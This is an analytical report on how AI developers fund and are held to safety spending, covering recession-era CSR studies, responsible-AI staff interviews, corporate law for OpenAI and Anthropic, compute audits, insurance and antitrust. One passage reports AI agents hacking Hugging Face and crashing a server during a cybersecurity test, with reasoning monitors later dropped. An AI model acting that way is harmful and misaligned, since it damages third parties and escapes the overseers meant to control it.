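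The explanation probably doesn't apply to AI safety, because safety researchers don't usually fear that an employer will stereotype them. But if they read that a company values safety because customers pay for it, they might reasonably worry that the safety team would shrink if customers stopped paying.

The reason given can also affect the company's own decision-makers. In *The Social Psychology of Inclusion*, Williams reports an experiment in which decision-makers were less likely to choose a Black job candidate after reading about profit and performance than after reading about civil rights law. The experiment compared profit with a legal duty, which may have worked better partly because people expect someone to enforce it.

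### What companies cut in the 2008–09 recession

Bansal, Jiang and Jung (2015), in *Managing Responsibly in Tough Economic Times*, followed 1,666 American companies from 2003 to 2009 and distinguished strategic programmes from tactical ones. According to *The value of tactical and strategic CSR during crises of trust* (2019), a master's thesis on the same period, strategic programmes have long-term aims, use a lot of resources and require changes to how the company works. Tactical programmes, such as a one-off donation, are short-term and cheap.

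Palmquist reports in *The Subtleties of CSR in Hard Times* that the recession clearly reduced social programmes overall, but that strategic ones held up better. Some companies increased their strategic programmes, perhaps to distinguish themselves from weaker competitors.

Flammer and Ioannou (2021), in *Strategic Management during the Financial Crisis*, compared companies whose long-term debt came due just before credit became expensive with companies whose debt came due just after. Companies had usually chosen those dates years earlier, so which of them had to borrow at the higher rates was largely luck. Those that did mostly saved money by cutting staff and investment in buildings and equipment, and they protected their social programmes better. This is stronger evidence about the effect of scarce money than a simple before-and-after comparison, in which falling sales and many other things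 changed at once.

There may have been a commercial reason to protect these programmes. Lins, Servaes and Tamayo (2017), in *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance*, found that shares in companies with strong social programmes returned four to seven percentage points more than other companies' shares during the crisis. They found no difference before or after it, so a manager who tested the programmes against the share price in 2006 would have seen no benefit.

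None of this research measured the reasons companies gave for their programmes. A strategic programme is often more profitable than a donation and also harder to dismantle, and either difference could explain why it survived. At an AI developer, a classifier that a model needs before release is strategic in this sense, and a grant to university researchers is tactical. Basic safety research is in between, because it is expensive but the company can usually stop it without changing a product.

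### Why the reason might matter

#### A financial reason invites a financial test

Suppose a safety team gets $10 million by promising to save the company $14 million. A year later, the finance department can identify only $6 million of savings, because nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. The team appears to have failed, but if the company had funded the same work out of duty, those figures would be of little use in deciding whether to continue it.

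A passage quoted in Inside the Arts' *There Is No Business Case For Social & Cultural Advancement* (2020) claims that when a company's performance declines, people who believe the business case for diversity are more likely to think its diversity programmes don't work and to support ending them. This finding comes closest to showing which budgets survive, but it is second-hand, so it is better treated as a plausible hypothesis. Judging spending by its commercial returns can also help a safety team. If the accounts showed that its work had saved $20 million, the team would have a good defence even against executives who feel no duty.

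#### Payment can displace a sense of duty

The usual example is a study of Israeli day-care centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They reported in 2000 that when some centres introduced a small fine for collecting children late, more parents came late, and continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and began to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

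A developer could make the same mistake by charging a product team $100,000 for every evaluation it skipped. A team about to earn $5 million from an early release would pay. A much larger penalty would probably work, so the lesson applies mainly to small penalties that replace a strong sense of obligation. Mayer and colleagues' finding about guilt fits this explanation, because a manager who sees a safety test as one investment among many has less reason to feel guilty about rejecting it.

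#### A moral reason may have no owner

Everyone in a company can agree that safety is important without anyone giving up part of a budget. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a former ethics worker at a large technology company said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a product launch.

Some safety policies specify who is responsible for resourcing safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives this responsibility to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The same person makes the final decision on whether to release a model. That person has enough authority to oversee the budget but is also under the most pressure to release.

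Leadership does seem to matter. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which combined a survey of product managers with interviews, found that the odds of various responsible-AI practices were 1.94 to 4.42 times as high when leaders were committed. A practice that occurs in 20 percent of cases without that commitment would occur in 33 to 52 percent with it. But leaders may commit most readily at companies that already do this work, so the survey can't show how much of the difference their commitment caused.

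### How responsible-AI staff win resources

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work, which covers fairness, privacy, transparency and related problems. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave priority to other AI development. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, and only two studies used controlled experiments, so it is better evidence of which arguments staff use than of whether those arguments work.

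Staff often appeal to long-term profit and reputation. They also cite laws, and some have made progress by showing that particular customers want a feature. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, all of whom mentioned the fear of bad publicity. Several kept lists of other companies' failures to show to managers. Bad publicity can also discourage the work. One company kept quiet about its responsible-AI work in case journalists decided it wasn't good enough.

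The people interviewed disagreed about moral appeals. One said appealing to colleagues' morals often worked, while another doubted any company would care much until the problem started "hurting their wallets". Both might be right if the first was asking for an engineer's help and the second for a budget. Several said hiring freezes had made it harder to continue the work, which suggests that comparing it to the social programmes that survived the 2008–09 recession is optimistic.

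Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics workers at technology companies. Some tried to persuade product teams to pay for ethics work out of their project budgets. This can work when a product manager is sympathetic, but the money depends on that relationship, and companies reorganise often (one intern had three bosses in three months).

Two 2025 studies describe similar problems. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, engineers who build recommendation systems at large technology companies said they could usually choose whether to follow the fairness team's advice. One engineer would normally remove a single feature if asked, but said a change needing a lot of work would probably require "another broader discussion". The legal team had more power, because engineers needed its approval to get data. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*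 found that people at all levels of seniority commonly left fairness out when it conflicted with performance or a deadline.

Better tools may not solve this. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports on observations of one technology organisation in 2023. The researchers had planned to improve its templates and checklists, but found that resistance from the staff who were supposed to use them was the more pressing problem.

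#### Translating safety into product metrics

Many of these workers present ethics as product quality. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used words such as "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Nearly everyone wants a better product, so teams are willing to meet with her. This approach works less well if the safest decision is to leave AI out of the product.

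A translation can also change what the company is trying to achieve. Wang and colleagues interviewed one person who had dealt with a team that wanted as much data as possible. This person told the team that people would talk more, and so give it more data, if its work were more transparent. If the team agreed and the prediction was right, users would get more transparency but would also reveal more about themselves. Someone concerned about privacy might think the users had lost more than they gained.

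Product teams often ask for proof in the metrics they already use. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong while he worked there. In this situation, a safety team that has to justify its work commercially can't meet the standard, and the company continues as before.

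Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, interviewed 21 experts on fairness in machine learning. Some described improving fairness only as far as they could without reducing a business metric by more than a set amount, a practice Smith (2025) explains in more detail in *Measuring the Immeasurable*. If the limit were a 0.5 percent fall in user engagement, a company would accept a change that reduced harm by 10 percent and engagement by 0.4 percent, but reject one that reduced harm by 60 percent and engagement by 0.6 percent. The company limits its loss of business and accepts whatever harm remains, which is the reverse of a risk ceiling.

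This arrangement is better than nothing, and one expert pointed out that a company without revenue can't do any fairness work. It suits problems that a team can reduce gradually without making the product much worse, but it is a poor way to decide whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Deng and colleagues also report that staff in many studies expected profit-based arguments to produce superficial compliance more often than real change.

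### How much of this applies to AI safety?

The interviews apply best to frontier developers, which also have launch deadlines, internal competition for computing power and managers who want measurable results. But most of the workers interviewed dealt with fairness, and companies can often measure unfair outcomes, such as a difference in error rates between men and women. A safety team trying to prevent a catastrophe has much less to measure, so a demand for financial proof could harm it more.

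The findings on moral language are harder to apply to AI safety budgets because a manager gives up very little by supporting recycling, while delaying a frontier model might cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Moral arguments could become less persuasive as the cost rises, or more persuasive if the manager's own family is in danger.

The recession studies describe companies that were short of money, while frontier developers have recently been short of chips and time. Safety research also competes directly with the company's main product for the same chips, which a charitable programme rarely does. Programmes built into a company's normal work probably survive both kinds of shortage better, but the recession studies give no reason to expect that this would protect research unconnected to a product.

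### A direct test

Researchers could recruit managers who already allocate computing power and put each in charge of 1,000 chips at an invented developer. The managers would divide the chips between a training run, customers and a safety project, in five stages:

1. Everyone receives the same facts about the project, which tries to detect whether a model is concealing its objectives.
2. A randomly chosen memo justifies the project by commercial returns, public duty or both, or gives no reason.
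3. Half of each group also learns that a named vice-president must approve any cut to the project.
4. The managers divide the chips. The company then loses 200 of them just as a rival releases a stronger model, and the managers divide the rest.
5. They learn that the project has not saved any money so far, and make a final decision.

The main result would be how much of its original share the project kept. If giving a financial reason leads people to judge the project on financial grounds, projects with a commercial memo should lose the most at the last stage. If moral reasons fail because nobody is responsible for the budget, naming a vice-president as responsible for it should help the duty group more than the others.

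Suppose that managers' decisions typically vary by 15 percentage points and that a difference of 5 points would be important. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference between two memos, the study would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 5², or about 141 managers for each memo and 564 in total. Testing whether the vice-president matters more in one group than another would take considerably more people, and frontier developers don't employ enough senior managers, so the researchers would have to include managers from cloud companies and smaller AI firms.

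The chips would be imaginary, so participants would lose nothing by being generous. Researchers could pay them according to the invented company's profits, but the payment might displace their sense of duty. Paying only half of them, chosen at random, would show whether it did.

A developer could then run a more realistic version with its own requests for compute. Staff would write a commercial and a moral case for each small safety project, using only reasons they believed, and a computer would choose which one managers saw first. The company would record how much compute each project received and how much it still had six months later. It should leave out any project that must be done before a model is released, because the wording of a memo shouldn't decide whether that work happens.

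## Can law, ownership or insurance hold a developer to its safety spending?

American and European law doesn't require a frontier developer to spend any particular amount on safety. Directors have wide discretion to fund safety work and only slightly less to cut it. The closest things to a budget requirement are a European commitment to give risk management appropriate resources and an agreement that entitles OpenAI's nonprofit parent to staff and support from the business it controls. Most other rules require developers to test their models or publish information, which costs money, but they let the company decide how much to spend.

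### What directors may do and what they must do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors owe those duties to the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely overrule a business decision if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. A board can therefore approve a very large safety budget if it plausibly connects the spending to the company's long-term value, for example by avoiding lawsuits, but it can also reject the same budget with as little legal risk.

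Directors can't openly put the public ahead of shareholders. In a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a measure that the site's controlling shareholders had defended as protecting its public-spirited culture. An ordinary company that justified its safety budget purely as a public duty would run a similar risk. Its lawyers will therefore probably tell it to give a commercial reason as well, whatever its real motive.

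The directors of a public benefit corporation can openly cite public duty as a reason for safety spending. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The first court ruling on how this balancing duty works came in July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. *Drakes Landing* concerned MPower, a student lender that was about to breach the terms of its debt. Its directors accepted emergency financing that could reduce the other shareholders' stake from 74.5 to 15 percent. Some shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have looked harder for a better deal.

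The court dismissed the suit. Directors of a public benefit corporation satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), the court read the last condition as excluding only waste, in which the company gets essentially nothing for its money. The shareholders also had to allege facts showing that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, but they complained only about the price.

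If Anthropic's board studied a thorough report on risk and then cut safety research from 6 to 3 percent of R&D compute, a shareholder who sued would probably lose. So would a shareholder who sued over an increase to 25 percent. The law lets a board spend on safety if it decides carefully, but doesn't require that spending, even from a careless board.

Public benefit corporation status does make a difference when somebody tries to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. Musk's price was so high that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could turn down a rich buyer who planned to close the safety team.

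#### Who can sue

A bystander can sue a developer for an injury, but she can't sue its directors for failing to balance her interests against profit, because the statute specifies that they don't owe that duty to her. Only shareholders can enforce it, and they need to own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made lawsuits much easier to bring. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 2 percent stake would be worth $20 billion, which few investors have, but thousands of funds and wealthy individuals could own $2 million of its shares. A shareholder who sued would still have to prove that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or wasteful, and any damages would normally go to the company rather than to the shareholder, so few have much reason to sue.

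Public benefit corporations must report to shareholders at least every two years on their objectives, the standards they use to measure progress, and the results. The board chooses the standards, so it could report safety's share of R&D compute or the number of safety papers the company's researchers published. The company doesn't have to make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

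#### The duty to watch for critical risks

Directors of every Delaware company have a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. They breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system for monitoring central risks, or if they consciously ignore what it reveals. Liability requires bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026).

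The leading example is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Jones Day (2019) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim proceed because the facts they alleged suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Managers reported on general operations but could choose whether to mention safety, and the court found this insufficient. JD Supra infers that courts will expect more from a board when the company's products could affect public health or safety. A frontier developer that has warned investors of catastrophe would struggle to argue that safety is a minor part of its business.

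Two suits against Boeing's directors show how far the duty of oversight goes. In 2021, a court allowed most of a suit over the two 737 MAX crashes to proceed, according to Mondaq's *Boeing decision suggests importance of board oversight over critical risks* (2021). In August 2026, a court dismissed the other suit. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that even frequent reports of serious, recurring risks don't establish bad faith. The directors must have consciously ignored a warning that clearly signaled illegality or imminent damage to the company, and the warning must be closely related to the harm that followed.

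A developer's board can probably satisfy this duty by making someone responsible for catastrophic risk, reading regular reports and asking questions about them. The company then has to pay for enough evaluation to produce the reports. But a court won't ask whether the company should have spent more, and a board could meet the duty without funding any basic research. Delaware courts have extended the duty to executives within their own areas, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An executive who hid bad test results from the board might therefore be sued personally.

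### OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed the change. They obtained a stricter rule for safety than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests.

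The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors of OpenAI's commercial company to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI had to put this rule in the company's charter, which gives public duty a much firmer legal basis than a blog post or a safety policy.

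But the rule has a large gap, because it excludes the commercial case but still allows the mixed justification. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who believes OpenAI must stay ahead of its rivals to achieve this could vote to move chips from safety research to a training run and honestly claim to have considered only the mission.

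It is also unclear whether dividing compute between teams counts as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's compliance, points out that the company hasn't publicly explained what "safety and security" covers. If the phrase covers only releases and security measures, directors can treat the safety team's share of compute as an ordinary business matter and weigh profit as usual.

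#### Powers over releases and resources

The OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee must approve the company's safety-related actions and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said there had been no pushback. The committee's power to delay a product gives managers a commercial reason to fund the tests it wants.

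The memorandum also requires the commercial company to provide, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this rule to obtain its own team of evaluators. However, the memorandum's examples of support don't mention compute, and the rule doesn't cover the needs of the company's own safety researchers.

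OpenAI's critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the business, although it has hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The committee's members are part-time directors. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, employees traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the company didn't need to stop the test. The company later patched a server that the agents had crashed, then resumed the tests without the monitors that read models' written reasoning. Nobody has disclosed whether the committee knew. The committee can do little with its power to stop dangerous work if it doesn't hear about the work in time, so a few full-time staff might be the most useful resource it could demand.

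Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The nonprofit's 26 percent stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. Kolter and Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research on learning from human preferences, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

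California's attorney general can take a dispute to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, but they can't instruct her. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies these beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Senior OpenAI staff must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and those meetings would be a good time to ask how much compute the safety teams received.

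### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of its seven directors. The founders' joint company holds a single special share that gives it a majority of the general vote, which elects the other three. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote that share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses if the joint company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

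This protects the safety budget from impatient investors better than from the founders' own decisions. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause nine months before it had any public shareholders.

The four directors the trust elects could outvote the other three and reject a budget. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that management bring even the release of a dangerous model to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One of its seats is empty, and its current members are a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, none of them known mainly for work on AI safety.

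Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outsiders can't easily assess how secure the trust is because the agreement governing it isn't public, as loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post written before the share sale.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's board | The trust chooses four, the founders three |
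| What directors may weigh in safety decisions | Only the mission | The public benefit, people affected and shareholders' returns |
| Who can overrule management on a release | The nonprofit's safety committee | A majority of the board |
| Rule on resources | The company must supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs | None made public |
| Main outside enforcer | Attorneys general | Shareholders with at least $2 million of shares |

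OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper than Anthropic's, and its committee has a specific power to stop releases. Anthropic's directors are probably more independent of investors than OpenAI's, since Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake and its investors can't outvote the founders. Both structures depend on what executives tell the people who oversee them. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) considers monitoring the greatest weakness at Anthropic, which has admitted that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models.

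### Duties to spend, test and disclose

Most of the current rules are about disclosure, and a developer could comply with a disclosure law by publishing an honest account of a tiny testing programme. A law that required specific tests would make developers pay for those tests, whatever they cost. A law that required spending would guarantee a budget but not useful work.

#### The European Union

The closest thing to a duty to spend is in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter commits its management body to overseeing the resources of everyone responsible for the most serious risks. These resources must include staff, money, information and computing power, in amounts appropriate to the risk. The code also calls for adequate computing power for evaluation teams.

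This is unusually well designed for the problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had, because it explicitly covers compute and makes senior management responsible for it. But it doesn't define "appropriate" as a number, so a company could defend 6 percent of R&D compute or 2 percent. Nobody will know the minimum until a regulator or court rejects a company's budget.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. But the AI Act applies to every company that offers such models in the EU, and the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is more than Anthropic spends on safety research in a year by the lower estimate.

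#### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York passed a similar law. Anthropic supports such laws and notes that both states also require system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks. Neither law sets a safety budget or specifies the tests a developer must run.

California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law may have a greater indirect effect, because a company that ignores its own framework is breaking the law once it is required to follow it. A board that knowingly allowed this would be in much more danger of breaching its *Caremark* duty.

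Making a promise enforceable also gives the company a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the Californian and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it is narrower than the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework and leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. OpenAI commits to working with outside testers in the voluntary document, but in the enforceable one it "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI can keep following the stricter document, but California can't fine it for abandoning commitments that appear only there.

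#### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. The commitment is voluntary, but meeting it requires spending on salaries and audit fees. It sets no minimum team size, so a group of seven, like the mission alignment team that OpenAI closed, could be enough.

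The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. Companies have to hire auditors a month earlier, before it is settled what the auditors should check, so a company could choose a firm whose expertise suits its own idea of an audit.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. The proposals mostly give the government power over models rather than budgets, but they could still increase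 spending a great deal, since a developer that needs approval to sell a model will pay for the tests the regulator wants.

Anthropic has proposed a similar federal law, with at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer and fines linked to worldwide revenue. Developers would find it much harder to treat such fines as a cost of doing business. A government could also use them to seriously damage a company it disliked, and Anthropic asks for safeguards against such misuse.

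### Could an auditor check a compute share?

A spending rule is enforceable only if somebody can measure the spending. Dean and Larsen describe how an audit of compute could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, the type of chip, the time and, for research, the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the log identifies the agent.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit, classifies each job with the help of AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute was idle.
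3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, known mistakes and an estimated error rate.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

They suggest starting with the framework California already requires, then moving the figures into financial disclosures or another channel with serious penalties for lying. They expect executives to check the figures more carefully if they could be liable for a false one.

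A company determined to cheat could get around the basic version. Dean and Larsen worry most that the company would run capability research on undeclared compute rented elsewhere, or label capability work as something else. Some customers also forbid developers to keep their prompts, so an auditor can't read those conversations to confirm that the traffic came from customers.

Dean and Larsen's random sample of 30 project descriptions would help to catch capability work relabelled as harmless. If projects were selected in proportion to their compute, and capability work made up 10 percent of the compute labelled as harmless, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one capability project (1 − 0.9³⁰). At 2 percent, the chance would be only 45 percent. A reader would also have to recognise from the description that the project was capability work.

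Dean and Larsen estimate that, with extra measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6 percent even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. No developer has adopted such a system. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could easily tell that a team with 1 or 2 percent hadn't received the 20 percent that OpenAI promised, but couldn't tell whether a developer had halved its safety research from 4 percent of compute to 2.

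The method also separates capability work from everything else, because it is meant to slow capability research. Everything else may include work that isn't about safety, such as a study of how customers use a chatbot. A safety pledge would therefore need a separate category for safety work and an auditor who could judge what belonged in it.

### Making the developer pay for harm

Governments can let developers set their own safety budgets but make them lose more when something goes wrong. When a court orders a developer to compensate victims, some of the victims' losses become a business cost for the developer. This works only if the victims can identify the developer and prove it is responsible, which is difficult when the harm is a slightly higher death rate or a virus designed with several different models. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended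 actions against third parties, so victims of a hack like the one on Hugging Face would have a clearer claim.

Courts could also make near misses more expensive. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have become catastrophes nobody could pay for. Suppose a rogue agent does $10 million of damage, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same failure would have done $400 billion. Punitive damages of $400 million for that risk would give every developer a strong reason to prevent similar failures. But the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and these would be 40 times as large. A legislature would probably have to change the rules.

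#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can help when a developer is too small to pay for the harm it might cause. In the earlier example, a developer that owned $20 billion and risked an $80 billion accident spent $10 million on safety, when the best budget for society was $20 million. The effect of compulsory insurance on that budget depends on how the insurer sets the premium:

| Insurance | Developer's most profitable safety budget |
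|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| Full cover, with a premium equal to the expected loss at its actual level of safety | $20 million |
| Full cover, with the same premium however careful it is | Nothing |
| The same premium however careful it is, but the developer pays the first $20 billion | $10 million |

If an insurer cuts the premium by exactly as much as extra safety spending reduces the expected harm, the developer behaves as though all the harm were its own. If the premium is fixed, extra safety spending saves the developer nothing, so it has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard.

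Insurance can therefore hold a developer to its safety spending only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout collects examples of insurers that did this well by inspecting clients, enforcing safety codes and paying for safety research. Critics cite insurers that set prices too low to win business, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophic accidents that affect outsiders, since buyers and courts already give companies some reason to prevent smaller accidents.

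He recommends a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer they own together. The requirement would bar a company from relying solely on an insurer it owns itself, because the company would then still bear its own losses. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Each buys about $500 million of commercial cover, and if an accident costs more, all of them must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. So every operator has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

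AI developers could share risk in the same way, but they would have to let a common insurer inspect their most valuable secrets. The risk would also be harder to price, because models change every few months and nobody has records of past AI catastrophes. No insurance policy could compensate for extinction, so governments would still need to require tests and have the power to stop a release.

### When rivals make a commitment together

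If competition makes it expensive for one developer to spend more on safety, developers could all agree to spend more. But American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are harshest on competitors who agree to raise prices or limit output. A pact to delay new models or cap training could look like a limit on output. An agreement to use the same test for biological weapons risks looks more like an industry standard, which courts usually judge by weighing its benefits against its effect on competition.

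Safety doesn't automatically excuse an agreement that restricts competition. An American engineering society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept the danger of competition as a defense. If AI developers defended a pact by arguing that racing is unsafe, a court could reject their defense too, even if they were right.

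Suspicion of agreements between competitors is reasonable, because competitors can also agree to do less. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment under an agreement that was supposed to promote joint research. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. If five AI developers each promised to spend exactly 10 percent of their R&D compute on safety, the most careful of them could no longer attract customers or researchers by spending 20 percent. A shared minimum avoids this problem, since any company can exceed it.

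Joint research is legally safer than joint restraint. A federal law on cooperative research requires courts to weigh a venture's benefits, and partners who notify the government in advance risk paying only actual damages instead of triple. Developers could use this law to split the cost of developing a method for detecting concealed objectives. They would have to be more careful about exchanging compute figures, because detailed plans would reveal when a rival expected to release its next model. An independent auditor could collect the figures and publish only past totals.

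Developers that want to slow down together are in a weaker position under antitrust law. Courts have long held that informal encouragement from officials doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. The staffing and auditing commitments in the White House accord should be fairly safe, since they don't restrict what anyone sells. If Congress required every frontier developer to meet the same minimum safety share, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement, and antitrust would no longer be a serious obstacle.
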